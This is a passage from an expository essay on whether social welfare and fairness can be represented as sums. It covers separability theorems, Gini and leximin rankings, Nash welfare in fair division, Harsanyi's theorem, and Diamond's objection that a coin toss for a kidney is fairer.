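Each sum is highest for a different distribution. Moving from (1, 30) to (4, 25) lowers the better-off person's welfare by 5 and raises the worse-off person's by only 3, so the plain total falls. But the sum of square roots rises, because the worse-off person's square root increases from 1 to 2 while the other's falls only from 5.48 to 5. The sum of logarithms depends on proportional changes. Moving from (4, 25) to (11, 11) multiplies the worse-off person's welfare by 2.75 and divides the other's by about 2.27, so that sum rises.

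Nash welfare also needs a meaningful zero, because adding the same amount to everyone's welfare can reverse its ranking of two outcomes. It ranks (11, 11) above (4, 25), since their products are 121 and 100. Adding 10 to everyone's welfare gives (21, 21) and (14, 35), with products of 441 and 490, so the unequal outcome now ranks first.

### The condition for a ranking to be a sum

When the parts are people, strong separability means that the welfare of those whom a choice leaves unaffected never influences which outcome is better.

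The economists Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999), in *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice*, state the theorem for welfare, drawing on results by Debreu and W. M. Gorman. It covers complete and transitive rankings for a fixed population of three or more people that meet three conditions:

- Continuity: small changes in welfare never make the ranking jump.
- Anonymity: only the pattern of welfare matters, so exchanging two people's levels makes no difference.
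- Strong Pareto: raising someone's welfare without lowering anyone else's is an improvement.

A sum f(u₁) + … + f(uₙ), with f continuous and increasing, represents such a ranking if and only if the ranking is strongly separable.

Every such sum is strongly separable. For the converse, continuity ensures that some continuous function represents the ranking. Gorman proved that if separable groups overlap, as {A, B} and {B, C} do, this function must be a sum of separate terms or an increasing transformation of such a sum. Anonymity then lets us use the same f for everyone.

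The theorem doesn't require f to be concave. As the legal scholar Matthew Adler points out, neither the Pigou–Dalton condition nor separability implies the other. The plain sum, for example, is separable but doesn't change when welfare is transferred from one person to another. If a ranking has a continuous additive representation, however, the ranking determines the shape of f, because the scores are unique except for their zero and unit, as *On Conditional Chisini Means and Risk Measures* (2022) notes in restating Debreu's result. The sum of square roots and the sum of logarithms therefore give different rankings of outcomes.

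With only two people, strong separability adds nothing to strong Pareto. If a choice leaves one person unaffected, strong Pareto already ranks the options by the other person's welfare. Whether welfare can be represented as a sum also depends on continuity and a wide range of possible welfare levels. In *A Theory of Network Games Part I*, Root and Sadler (2026) study a related sum over a player's opponents in a game. They show that without such assumptions, one may have to check arbitrarily long lists of comparisons to be sure that a sum exists. The doughnut proof needed only two comparisons.

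### Weights that depend on rank

Gini welfare functions favour equality in a way that breaks separability. They order people from worst-off to best-off, multiply each person's welfare by a weight for that position, and add the results. With three people, weights of 5, 3 and 1 give the ranking of outcomes that corresponds to the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality. The simpler weights 3, 2 and 1 also define a Gini welfare function.

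Suppose that two people could have either (8, 8) or (4, 15), and that the choice doesn't affect a third person.

| Third person's welfare | Score with (8, 8) | Score with (4, 15) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3×8 + 2×8 + 1×20 = 60 | 3×4 + 2×15 + 1×20 = 62 |
| 0 | 3×0 + 2×8 + 1×8 = 24 | 3×0 + 2×4 + 1×15 = 23 |

Choosing (4, 15) over (8, 8) takes 4 from one person and gives the other 7. If the third person has 20, these two hold the lowest two positions, so the loss counts for 4 × 3 = 12 and the gain for 7 × 2 = 14. If the third person has 0, they each move up a position, so the loss counts for 4 × 2 = 8 and the gain for only 7 × 1 = 7. No choice of f lets a sum over people match both rows. The weights 5, 3 and 1 also reverse the ranking, with (4, 15) ahead by 85 to 84 when the third person has 20 and (8, 8) ahead by 32 to 27 when the third person has 0.

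A two-person example shows why the theorem requires at least three people. Suppose we rank outcomes by a weighted sum of welfare, with weight 2 on the worse-off person and 1 on the better-off. This ranking is continuous and anonymous, and it satisfies strong Pareto, so with two people it is automatically separable. Suppose it could also be represented by adding up f(welfare) for the two people, with f(0) = 0.

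- (1, 1) and (0, 3) both score 3, so f(3) = 2f(1).
- (1, 3) and (0, 5) both score 5, so f(5) = 3f(1).
- (1, 5) and (0, 7) both score 7, so f(7) = 4f(1).
- (3, 3) and (0, 9) both score 9, so f(9) = 2f(3) = 4f(1).

Then f(7) = f(9), and (0, 7) would be as good as (0, 9), which it is not.

As with virtue and happiness, the score can be written as a sum again by adding interaction terms. With weights 3, 2 and 1, it equals everyone's welfare added together, plus the welfare of the worse-off person in each pair. For (4, 15, 20) this gives 39 + (4 + 4 + 15) = 62. This sum has one extra term for every pair, or 4,950 extra terms for a hundred people, and each requires comparing two people.

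In *Relative Priority*, the philosopher Lara Buchak defends giving people more weight because they are worse off than others. She denies both that inequality is bad in itself and that gains matter more at lower absolute levels of welfare. So one can reject the prioritarian sum without valuing equality for its own sake.

### Maximin and leximin

Maximin ranks outcomes by the welfare of the worst-off person alone. Even with two people, this ranking can't be represented by adding up a score for each person's welfare. If Ann's welfare is 1, maximin ranks the outcome the same whether Ben's is 2 or 3, so a sum would have to give Ben the same score for both. But if Ann's welfare is 10, maximin ranks the outcome higher when Ben's is 3, so the two scores would have to differ. Maximin is continuous and anonymous, but it fails strong Pareto because it gives no weight to a gain for someone who is already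 better off than the worst-off person.

Leximin removes that defect by breaking ties. If the worst-off people in two outcomes are equally well off, it compares the second worst-off, then the third, and so on. The economist Amartya Sen introduced it, and Broome reports that Parfit thought leximin, not maximin, was John Rawls's true view about equality. Leximin is strongly separable and satisfies the Pigou–Dalton condition, so Broome counts it as prioritarian. But when welfare can take any value, no function, additive or otherwise, represents it. Leximin isn't continuous. It ranks (1, 1) above (0.999, 100), and would do so however slightly the first number fell below 1, but it ranks (1, 100) above (1, 1).

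This difficulty depends on welfare varying by arbitrarily small amounts. If three people's levels are always whole numbers, the sum with f(u) = −1/4ᵘ gives exactly the leximin order. One person at level 2 contributes −1/16, which outweighs the −3/64 contributed by three people at level 3. If two outcomes have the same lowest level, those equal terms cancel and the other people's levels decide the comparison. With this f, raising someone from 0 to 1 counts about a million times as much as raising someone from 10 to 11. Restricting levels to whole numbers does not help maximin, because the case of Ann and Ben used only whole numbers.

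### Whether unaffected people should make a difference

So anyone who accepts the theorem's other conditions has to decide whether unaffected people should influence a ranking. If they should, and the third person in the Gini example died centuries ago, then the choice between (8, 8) and (4, 15) for two living people depends on how well that person's life went. A government would then have to find out how well people in the past had lived before it could set a tax.

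Blackorby and colleagues report that a much weaker condition can replace full separability in a version of the theorem that includes dates of birth and lengths of life. This condition is only that people whose lives are already over make no difference. Given suitable versions of the other conditions, ignoring the dead therefore leads to a sum over everyone. This seems a strong argument for separability, even against an egalitarian who thinks comparisons matter only among people who live at the same time, although an egalitarian could still reject one of the other conditions.

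Parfit relied on a different argument, the levelling-down objection. Suppose the better-off person in (4, 25) falls to 4 and nobody gains. Parfit held that anyone who thinks inequality is bad in itself must consider (4, 4) better in one respect, even though it is better for no one. He held that a prioritarian does not have to accept this conclusion.

Broome replies with a value function that multiplies people's welfare in pairs and adds the products, which for three people is u₁u₂ + u₁u₃ + u₂u₃. It satisfies the Pigou–Dalton condition but isn't separable, because how it ranks two people's welfare levels can depend on the third person's. When the third person has 1, (8, 8) scores 80 and (4, 15) scores 79, but when the third person has 20, (8, 8) scores 384 and (4, 15) scores 440. Yet levelling down raises none of the products, so it does not seem to be an improvement in any respect under this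 function.

Broome adds that a prioritarian's sum can be rewritten as total welfare minus a penalty for inequality. Under the square-root sum, (4, 25) is exactly as good as giving both people 12.25, since both come to 7. The total welfare in (4, 25) is 29, which exceeds 2 × 12.25 = 24.5 by 4.5, so the penalty is 4.5. Levelling down to (4, 4) reduces the penalty to 0, so if this improves things in one respect on the egalitarian view, it does on the prioritarian view too. Parfit would say that only egalitarians care about the penalty for its own sake. Broome sees no such difference between the two formulas, and it is impossible to find one from the ranking alone. He thinks the best argument for separability is Harsanyi's theorem, which derives it from assumptions about choice under uncertainty.

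Fleurbaey (2015), in *Equality versus Priority*, argues that one can like both equality and separability, so some egalitarians and prioritarians may have the same preferences for different reasons. Broome (2015), in a paper with the same main title, defends the distinction between egalitarianism and prioritarianism. He describes two alternatives, G and H, where egalitarians must think G is better and prioritarians must think the two are equally good.

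Broome's case involves chance, and a coin toss can illustrate it. Gamble G gives two people welfare levels of (1, 1) on heads and (2, 2) on tails, while gamble H gives them (1, 2) on heads and (2, 1) on tails. Each person has an even chance of 1 or 2 under both gambles. H always produces inequality and G never does, so an egalitarian has a reason to choose G. A prioritarian who sums f(welfare) across people and averages over heads and tails gets f(1) + f(2) for both gambles, whatever f is. The two views therefore differ over gambles, but Fleurbaey's point about sure outcomes still holds unless "egalitarian" is defined to exclude anyone with a separable ranking, as Broome defines it.

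In a third paper from the exchange, Hausman (2015) calls the choice between the two labels misconceived. He thinks the real question is why inequalities matter, and answers that reducing them serves a commitment to people's equal moral status. That may explain why someone favours equality, but it doesn't settle whether unaffected people should count.

Broome also doubts whether prioritarianism is intelligible. Suppose a prioritarian adds up the square roots of people's welfare, while a utilitarian uses those square roots as the measure of welfare and adds them up. They rank all sure outcomes identically. The prioritarian says that going from 4 to 16 is three times as large a benefit as going from 0 to 4 but that the two gains matter equally, while the utilitarian says they are equally large. Prioritarians therefore need a measure of benefits that doesn't depend on how much the benefits matter.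 McCarthy characterises the priority view without such a measure, but still concludes that it fails on ethical and conceptual grounds. Broome's doubt doesn't undermine additivity for sure outcomes, because both parties accept the same ranking and represent it by a sum.

### Whether fairness is comparative

People often use "fair" to describe how well an outcome respects claims, not how it distributes welfare. On Broome's account, fairness requires satisfying people's claims to a good in proportion to their strength. If a debtor owes one person 10 and another 30 but has only 20, the fair payments are 5 and 15. The account is strictly comparative. *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes him as holding that fairness "has been perfectly achieved" when all candidates with equal claims get the same amount, even if they get nothing.

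Suppose two people have equal claims to a medicine. In Broome's sense of fairness, giving a dose to both people is exactly as fair as giving one to neither, and giving a dose to only one person is less fair. This ranking has the doughnut pattern again, so no sum over the two people represents it.

Several philosophers want fairness to include a non-comparative element. *Fairness Between Competing Claims*, by Ben Saunders, criticises Broome's view that fairness does not itself require the satisfaction of claims. *To be fair claims have amounts and strengths* names Brad Hooker, Hugh Lazenby and Benjamin Curtis as others who would add such an element. How much weight it gets can decide whether a sum is possible. If equal treatment earns 1 point and each satisfied claim earns s points, "neither" scores 1, "only one" scores s, and "both" scores 2s + 1. If s is below 1, treating only one person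 is still worse than treating neither, so the reversal remains. If s is above 1, treating another person is always an improvement, and counting satisfied claims gives the right order.

We could also still add up welfare if we counted unfairness as a loss of welfare to the untreated person. But someone would have to compare the two people before adding, as with the extra item for equal numbers of doughnuts.

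### Envy and the sum of logarithms

Envy-freeness, another comparative standard, requires that nobody prefer another person's share to their own. It is often impossible to meet when people divide things they can't cut up, such as houses or jewellery. If two people want the same ring, one of them will go without and envy the other. Researchers therefore use a weaker standard, envy-freeness up to one good, which requires that if one person envies another, removing some single good from the other's share would end the envy. When two people divide three identical rings, the person with one may envy the person with two, but would not if one of those two were gone. Giving all three to one person fails this standard because the other person would still envy them after one ring was removed.

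Here a person's utility is the total value they place on the goods they receive. An additive welfarist rule picks an allocation that maximises the sum of f(utility) over people, for some increasing function f. Ioannis Caragiannis and colleagues showed in 2019 that maximising Nash welfare always meets the weaker standard, provided that some allocation gives everyone positive utility. In *A Characterization of Maximum Nash Welfare for Indivisible Goods* (2022), Suksompong proved that no other additive welfarist rule guarantees this. In *Extending the Characterization of Maximum Nash Welfare* (2023), Yuen and Suksompong extended the result to rules that maximise any function of people's utilities, additive or not. In *On the Fairness of Additive Welfarist Rules* (2025), Celine, Suksompong and Yuen showed that among additive rules Nash welfare remains the only one even if each person values all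 the goods equally.

The square-root sum fails in an example with numbers from that paper. Ann values each of two identical goods at 6, and Ben values each at 1.

| Allocation | Sum of square roots | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Ann gets both | √12 + 0 ≈ 3.46 | 12 × 0 = 0 |
| One each | √6 + 1 ≈ 3.45 | 6 × 1 = 6 |
| Ben gets both | 0 + √2 ≈ 1.41 | 0 × 2 = 0 |

The square-root rule gives both goods to Ann. Ben would still envy her if one of the goods were removed, so the allocation fails the test. The Nash rule gives Ann and Ben one good each.

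The general argument uses the same situation with more goods. When two people divide 2(k + 1) identical goods, only an equal split passes the test. Say that one person values each good at a and the other at b. The rule must never gain by moving a good from the second person to the first, so f has to satisfy

f((k + 1)b) − f(kb) > f((k + 2)a) − f((k + 1)a)

for all positive a and b. With square roots, the right-hand side grows without limit as a increases, so the inequality eventually fails. With logarithms, a and b cancel, leaving log((k + 1)/k) > log((k + 2)/(k + 1)), which is always true. Celine and colleagues prove that, if f is continuous for positive utilities, only the logarithm works, apart from changes of zero and unit. Whether Ben envies Ann depends only on how he compares the two shares, so doubling all his numbers changes nothing. The logarithm is the only f that makes the chosen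 allocation equally insensitive to such changes.

More rules qualify if values must be whole numbers, as they are on Spliddit, a website for fair division. One of them, harmonic welfare, uses f(u) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/u. It can avoid a serious drawback of Nash welfare, which Celine and colleagues illustrate with an example, given here for ten people and ten goods. Person 1 values only good 1, at 10. Every other person values the good with their own number at 1 and the good before it at 9. Only one allocation gives everyone something they value, and it leaves person 1 with 10 and the other nine with 1 each, a total of 19. Nash welfare selects this allocation because any zero makes the product zero. Harmonic welfare selects one that leaves person 2 with 0, person 1 with 10, seven people with 9 each and the remaining person with 10. The total is 83, and the allocation also passes the envy test.

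Celine, Suksompong and Teh (2026), in *Characterizing Maximum Nash Welfare*, relax the standard further by allowing the removal of any fixed number k of goods. They show that when values can be any non-negative number, Nash welfare is still the only rule based on a continuous, strictly increasing function of people's utilities that always meets this standard. For example, if Ann and Ben divide 70 goods that she values at 6 each and he values at 1 each, the square-root rule gives her 60 and him 10, so 50 of her goods would have to be removed to end his envy. With enough goods, the square-root rule fails for any k.

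The guarantee covers only the allocation with the highest Nash welfare. Suppose two people both value one good at 10 and each of fourteen others at 1. If one person gets the large good and seven small ones and the other gets the remaining seven, the allocation passes the test, because the two bundles are equal in value once the large good is removed. The product is 17 × 7 = 119. If one person gets only the large good and the other gets all fourteen small ones, the allocation fails the test but has a higher product, 10 × 14 = 140. The highest possible product is 12 × 12 = 144, reached when one person gets the large good and two small ones and the other gets the remaining twelve. Neither person then envies the other.

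## Adding up over chances, when a lottery is fairer

If two people want the same ring, many people think it would be fairer for the owner to toss a coin than simply to give it to one of them. Expected utility, which adds up the utilities of possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, has trouble explaining why. This is also a problem for adding up utilities across people, because the best-known argument for doing so starts from assumptions about gambles.

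### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, gave the argument. It has three premises:

- What is better for each person, among gambles, satisfies the axioms of expected utility.
- What is morally better, among gambles, satisfies them too.
- Ex ante Pareto: gambles that are equally good for everyone are equally good morally, and a gamble that is better for someone and at least as good for everyone else is morally better.

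"Ex ante" means before chance has settled the result. In Mongin's (1994) version, the conclusion is that moral utility equals a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b, where u₁ to uₙ are the individuals' utilities, and the weights a₁ to aₙ and b are constants. Harsanyi's original version needed only the part of ex ante Pareto about equally good gambles. The other part makes the weights positive.

*Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) uses an example with fruit to show where the sum comes from. Ann and Ben both like bananas best and coconuts least, so a banana has utility 1 for each of them and a coconut has utility 0. An apple has utility a for Ann, and a strawberry has utility s for Ben. V(a, s) is the moral utility of giving Ann an apple and Ben a strawberry, on a scale where two bananas score 1 and two coconuts score 0.

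1. Compare two coins. With the first, heads gives Ann her apple and Ben his strawberry, and tails gives them both coconuts. With the second, heads gives Ann her apple and Ben a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Ben his strawberry. Each person has the same chances with either coin, so by ex ante Pareto the coins are equally good.
2. Moral utility follows expected utility, so ½V(a, s) + ½V(0, 0) = ½V(a, 0) + ½V(0, s). Since V(0, 0) is 0, it follows that V(a, s) = V(a, 0) + V(0, s).
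3. If Ben gets a coconut whatever happens, only Ann's good is at stake. For her, an apple is exactly as good as a gamble with probability a of a banana and otherwise a coconut, so V(a, 0) = a·V(1, 0). By the same reasoning, V(0, s) = s·V(0, 1).

If w = V(1, 0) and v = V(0, 1), then V(a, s) = w·a + v·s, a weighted sum of the two utilities.

Amartya Sen objected that these utilities need not measure welfare. Suppose everyone's utility is the square root of their welfare. The sum of utilities then ranks welfare levels of (5, 5) above (10, 0), as a prioritarian would, and each person prefers a welfare of 5 for certain to an even chance of 10 or 0. So the theorem doesn't prove that we should add up welfare. But it ties concern for worse-off people to caution about risk, because the same curve produces both.

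### Diamond's coin toss

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, Diamond (1967) rejected the premise that moral evaluation satisfies the axioms of expected utility. Suppose a hospital has one kidney and two patients, Ann and Ben, who have equal claims to it and would benefit equally. The hospital can toss a fair coin or give the kidney to Ann.

| | Heads | Tails |
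|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | Ann gets the kidney | Ben gets the kidney |
| Give it to Ann | Ann gets the kidney | Ann gets the kidney |

Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives Ben a "fair shake". But if it is equally good for either patient to get the kidney, both outcomes have the same utility, say 1. Tossing the coin then has an expected utility of ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1, the same as giving the kidney to Ann. A biased coin that favours Ann 99 times in 100 also has an expected utility of 1.

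Favouring equality among outcomes does not break the tie. The sum of square roots, the product and maximin each give (1, 0) and (0, 1) the same value, so the average over the lottery is that value too. Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, trace the tie to a principle called state dominance: if one option leads to at least as good an outcome as another however chance turns out, it is at least as good overall. The independence axiom, under which we ignore what two gambles have in common, also implies a tie. Both options give Ann the kidney on heads, so only tails matters, and there the outcomes are equally good.

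### Fair chances and fair results

Diamond's objection concerns ex ante fairness, which is fairness in people's prospects, while ex post fairness concerns what they actually receive. *Assessing risky social decisions* (Fleurbaey, 2006) separates the two by comparing three gambles. Each prize is worth 1 to whoever receives it, and the gamble called "both or neither" has enough prizes for two people.

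| Gamble | Heads | Tails | Expected utilities (Ann, Ben) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann wins for sure | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1, 0 |
| One winner by coin | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | ½, ½ |
| Both or neither | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | ½, ½ |

The expected total is 1 in every row, so the gambles tie under Harsanyi's sum. Fleurbaey's intuition is that "both or neither" is best and "Ann wins for sure" is worst. Preferring one winner by coin to Ann's sure win is a judgement about ex ante fairness, and it conflicts with expected utility at the moral level. Preferring "both or neither" to one winner by coin is a judgement about ex post fairness, and it conflicts with ex ante Pareto because each person has the same chances in the two gambles.

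Likewise, in the fruit argument, someone who cares about ex post fairness will reject step 1, because with one coin Ann and Ben do well or badly together, and with the other coin exactly one of them gets a coconut. Someone who cares only about ex ante fairness can accept step 1 and reject step 2.

One can care about both. Fleurbaey mentions a proposal by Ben Porath and colleagues to take a weighted sum of an ex ante and an ex post score. A simple version averages the lower of the two expected utilities, which is 0, ½ and ½ for the three gambles, with the expected welfare of whoever ends up worse off, which is 0, 0 and ½. The averages are 0, ¼ and ½, which rank the gambles in the intuitive order. But this formula violates two of Harsanyi's premises instead of one.

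"Both or neither" looks less attractive when lives are at stake, and Ralph Keeney found that a planner who uses expected utility and looks only at the number of deaths cannot favour both sharing risk and avoiding catastrophes. Suppose Ann and Ben each face an independent even risk of death. The chances of no deaths, one death and two deaths are ¼, ½ and ¼. Keeney's principle of risk equity says this is better than one of them dying for certain, which has chances of 0, 1 and 0. Now suppose they face a single shared risk, with chances of ½, 0 and ½. Replacing the certain death with independent risks moves ½ of the probability from one death to the other two results, split equally. Replacing independent risks with the shared risk makes the same change again. Since expected utility is linear in probabilities, the planner must approve of both changes or neither. A planner who accepts risk equity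 must therefore prefer an even chance of two deaths to one certain death, but many people want to avoid catastrophes and would accept the certain death instead.

### Broome's re-description

Broome replies to Diamond that the table leaves out unfairness. If the hospital simply gives the kidney to Ann, it treats Ben unfairly in a way that it wouldn't if he lost a coin toss, so the two outcomes in which Ann gets the kidney need separate scores. Broome counts unfairness as a harm to the person who suffers it, which means it lowers Ben's own utility. Suppose getting the kidney is worth 1, losing a fair draw is worth 0 and never having had a chance is worth −0.2.

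| | Heads | Tails | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | Ann wins a fair draw (1), Ben loses it (0) | Ben wins a fair draw (1), Ann loses it (0) | 1 |
| Give it to Ann | Ann gets the kidney (1), Ben never had a chance (−0.2) | Ann gets the kidney (1), Ben never had a chance (−0.2) | 0.8 |

The coin toss now scores higher, and would do so however small the harm was. The calculation adds over people and over chances, as Harsanyi's theorem requires. State dominance also holds, because the coin toss has the better outcome whether the coin lands heads or tails. Someone who doubts that unfairness makes Ben's life worse could instead subtract the 0.2 directly from the moral total. That would still satisfy state dominance, but the total would no longer be a sum of people's utilities.

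On Broome's comparative account of fairness, a coin toss is still somewhat unfair, because it gives Ann and Ben equal chances but not equal results. *Treating Broome Fairly* concludes that a lottery is always fairer than giving the good to one person outright, but less fair than giving it to nobody. Suppose the good is worth b and the remaining unfairness of a lottery subtracts 0.05 from the score. Tossing a coin then scores b − 0.05, giving the good to Ann scores b − 0.2 and withholding it scores 0. With a kidney worth 1, the hospital should toss the coin. If b were only 0.03, withholding the good would be best. The paper's example is children who would rather have no family outing than see a sibling win the draw to choose it.

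### Whether re-description makes the axioms empty

The repair works because the two options no longer have an outcome in common. But the sum can then represent the opposite preference too. Someone who hates gambling could score a kidney won on a coin toss at 0.7, and giving the kidney to Ann without a toss would then score higher. If people may always divide outcomes further, expected utility doesn't rule out either preference.

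Broome saw this danger himself. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, discusses Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences form a circle, which transitivity forbids. But Maurice may say that staying at home is cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering, but not when it is Rome. He then has four options instead of three, and they form a consistent order from most to least preferred: home instead of Rome, Rome, mountaineering, home instead of mountaineering. Splitting options in this way would excuse any circular preferences.

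Broome answers that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. A variant of this rule allows every distinction but requires people to be indifferent where a distinction gives them no good reason for a preference. Under either rule, losing a fair draw can differ in value from never having had a chance, provided it is rational to care about fair draws, while the day of the week on which the draw takes place presumably makes no difference.

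This stops the axioms from being empty, but it means that someone has to decide what is worth caring about before applying them. Harsanyi doubted that randomising made anything fairer, so he could have used Broome's rule to merge the outcomes that Broome separates, and the tie would have returned. The axioms therefore can't settle the dispute between Harsanyi and Broome.

The philosopher James Dreier would rather rely on a person's own preferences. He would ask Maurice to imagine choosing between mountaineering and staying at home *as if the alternative were Rome*. Maurice could never face that choice, but if he would choose home, he cares about the distinction. Mamou objects that this may test the wrong distinction. Another person with the same circle of preferences might feel homesick in Rome only when she could have stayed at home. Her reason seems as good as his, but it separates two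 kinds of visit to Rome rather than two kinds of day at home.

Fair draws raise a similar difficulty about imaginary choices. Ben can lose a fair draw only if somebody holds one. If the hospital tossed a coin to decide whether to hold a draw or send the kidney elsewhere, Ben and Ann would each have a ¼ chance of losing a fair draw. But no procedure gives Ben a 90% chance of losing a fair draw to Ann and Ann a 10% chance of losing one to him, because a draw with those odds would not be fair. Expected utility theory requires such gambles because it measures the utility of an outcome by finding which mixture of a better and a worse one is exactly as good.

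Harsanyi's proof also assumes that any result for Ann can occur together with any result for Ben. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk think this assumption is harmless because ethics can consider situations that are merely logically possible, but it is logically impossible for Ann and Ben to both win a fair draw for one kidney. Other proofs of the original theorem don't need this assumption, but the weights are then no longer unique.

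A defender of Broome could treat the utilities as attitudes to news. Someone who knows that the hospital held a fair draw yesterday may be 90% sure that Ben lost, and can consider how welcome that would be. This gives the missing gambles a meaning, but the hospital still can't choose them. The axioms exclude little among the options it does have, because the outcomes of each draw may need their own scores. A draw with odds of 70 to 30, for example, is less fair than an even one and fairer than one with odds of 90 to 10.

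### Putting the chances into the formula

Instead of re-describing outcomes, one can change the formula. Grant, Kajii and colleagues (2009), in *Generalized Utilitarianism and Harsanyi's Impartial Observer Theorem*, study a welfare function of the form

V = z₁φ₁(U₁) + z₂φ₂(U₂) + … + zₙφₙ(Uₙ)

where Uᵢ is person i's expected utility and each φᵢ is an increasing function. The weights come from another of Harsanyi's arguments, in which an impartial observer imagines not knowing which person she will be, and zᵢ is her probability of being person i. Let each z be ½ and each φ the square root. Tossing a coin for the kidney gives both patients an expected utility of ½, so V is √½ ≈ 0.71. Giving it to Ann yields ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5.

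The prioritarian sum applies the curve to results before averaging over chances, so it leaves the two options tied. Generalised utilitarianism averages first and then applies the same curve, so its formula is still a sum over people but no longer a sum over chances.

Harsanyi argued in 1975 that a lottery was unnecessary because "the great lottery of (pre-)life" had already given every child an equal chance of being each individual. Grant and colleagues distinguish "accidents of birth", the imaginary chances of being someone else, from "life chances", the real chances that people face. They prove that the φ functions are concave exactly when the observer prefers life chances to accidents of birth, and that she is a utilitarian exactly when she is indifferent between them. Harsanyi's argument therefore depends on treating the two as equivalent, which is hard to accept on Ben's behalf because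 the imaginary lottery never gave him any chance of getting the kidney.

Peter Hammond raised a more practical objection in 1983. Suppose the hospital tosses the coin and Ann wins. It can now give her the kidney, which scores 0.5, or toss again, which scores 0.71. The same is true after every toss, so a hospital that always prefers the fairer option will never operate.

Hammond assumed that decisions should be consistent over time and should depend only on future possibilities. Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal dropped the second assumption in 1992. They kept expected utility for individuals but made social welfare a quadratic function of people's expected utilities. The product of two expected utilities is a simple example. If Ann's chance of getting the kidney is p and Ben's is 1 − p, the product is p(1 − p), which is 0 if Ann is certain to get it, 0.21 if her chance is 70% and 0.25 if it is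 even. If Ann wins an even draw, the hospital should keep to the result because Ben has already had his chance.

This seems a good answer to Hammond. Judged from the start, a plan to toss twice gives each patient the same even chance as a plan to toss once, so the second toss gains nothing. But two hospitals with identical patients and kidneys may now have to act differently only because one has already tossed a coin. Fleurbaey points out that one could restore Hammond's assumption by including the past in the description of each outcome, but that the assumption would then rule out little, which is the emptiness problem again.

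### What a fair chance leaves out

A welfare function that depends only on expected utilities leaves out ex post fairness. Suppose the hospital could offer both patients a treatment worth 0.5 each instead of giving one of them a kidney. Generalised utilitarianism with square roots ranks this equally with the coin toss. In *Equally-Distributed Equivalent Utility, Ex Post Egalitarianism and Utilitarianism*, Grant, Kajii and colleagues (2011) study a formula based on a proposal by Fleurbaey. For each outcome, the formula finds the utility level that would be just as good as that outcome if everyone had it, then averages those levels over chances. With square roots, the equal level for (1, 0) is the square of ½(1 + 0), or 0.25.

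| Option | Generalised utilitarian score | Expected equal level |
|---|---|---|
| Give the kidney to Ann | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Toss a coin for it | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| Give both the lesser treatment | 0.71 | 0.5 |

Neither column ranks both the coin toss above giving Ann the kidney and the lesser treatment above the coin toss. Grant and colleagues show that when there are at least three people with varied enough preferences, only utilitarians satisfy the axioms behind both formulas. A utilitarian ranks all three options equally.

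Fleurbaey argues that tossing a coin for the kidney is just as good as giving it to Ann. The argument starts with a device that has the winner's name written on it. If the name is "Ann", using the device is no different from giving her the kidney, and if it is "Ben", an impartial judge will consider that equally good. Hiding the name should make no difference, Fleurbaey argues, because the judge's evaluation is the same for either name. A coin is also such a device, because its starting position and the force of the toss determine how it will land. An omniscient judge would know who was going to win, and an impartial judge who doesn't know should evaluate the options in the same way.

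The step of hiding the name applies state dominance, so it is unlikely to persuade anyone who follows Diamond. But the example does show that not knowing the winner is not enough to make a procedure fair. If the manager secretly wrote down his niece's name, hiding it doesn't help Ben. Fleurbaey also suggests that giving the prize to Ann seems worse partly because we suspect favouritism. He thinks that if an earlier coin toss had selected her, giving her the prize could well be equivalent to tossing a coin now. Someone who cares about fair chances can agree, because the earlier toss would already have given Ben a fair chance.

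### Chances as something good for people

Stefánsson (2023), in *In Defence of Pigou–Dalton for Chances*, extends Diamond's idea beyond ties between two people with equal claims. Ahmed has a 50% chance of surviving the next year and Bogart has about a 67% chance, but their situations are otherwise alike. A hospital can raise only one of these chances, by ten percentage points. The expected number of survivors is the same either way, so theories that add up over outcomes rank the two options equally. Stefánsson thinks the hospital should help Ahmed, because his chance is lower. The paper's principle takes the Pigou–Dalton condition, which favours moving welfare to someone worse off, and applies it to chances.

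With a further assumption about adding up small benefits, it also favours rescuing a trapped miner over making the mine safer. Suppose a rescue would raise one miner's chance of survival from 0 to 0.98, and spending the same money on safety would raise the chances of a hundred others from 0.98 to 0.9898 each. Each policy saves 0.98 lives on average, but the trapped miner starts with by far the worst chance.

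The principle violates state dominance, so Stefánsson offers a separate reason for rejecting state dominance in social choices. Suppose Ann likes taking risks with her own welfare and Ben dislikes it. One of them must take an even chance of 30 or 70, and the other gets 50 for certain.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Ann takes the risk | (30, 50) | (70, 50) |
| Ben takes the risk | (50, 30) | (50, 70) |

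They both want Ann to take it. But whether the coin lands heads or tails, the two options differ only in who has which level of welfare. An impartial planner who accepts state dominance must therefore be indifferent between them, and so disregards a preference that both people share, even though satisfying it would harm nobody.

The argument assumes that welfare has a measure independent of attitudes to risk. If we instead measured Ann's welfare by her choices among gambles, 50 could not be the midpoint between 30 and 70 for her, and the numbers in the table would change. Stefánsson accepts that this alternative is coherent and thinks the choice between the measures depends on theoretical purpose. But Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, who are sympathetic to Harsanyi, find that if we add impartiality about welfare levels to his premises, everyone must have the same attitude to risk, which they call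 incredible.

State dominance still has to fail in Diamond's case, where the patients' attitudes to risk may be identical. Bradley and Stefánsson work out when favouring the coin toss is consistent with ex ante Pareto. Suppose a planner can give $100 to Ann or toss a coin to decide whether she or Bob gets it, and considers one person having $100 and the other nothing as good as both having $40. If an even chance of $100 is as good for each person as $50 for certain, the coin toss is better. If it is only as good as $30, giving the money to Ann is better. In general, the coin toss is better only if the planner dislikes inequality more than the people dislike risk.

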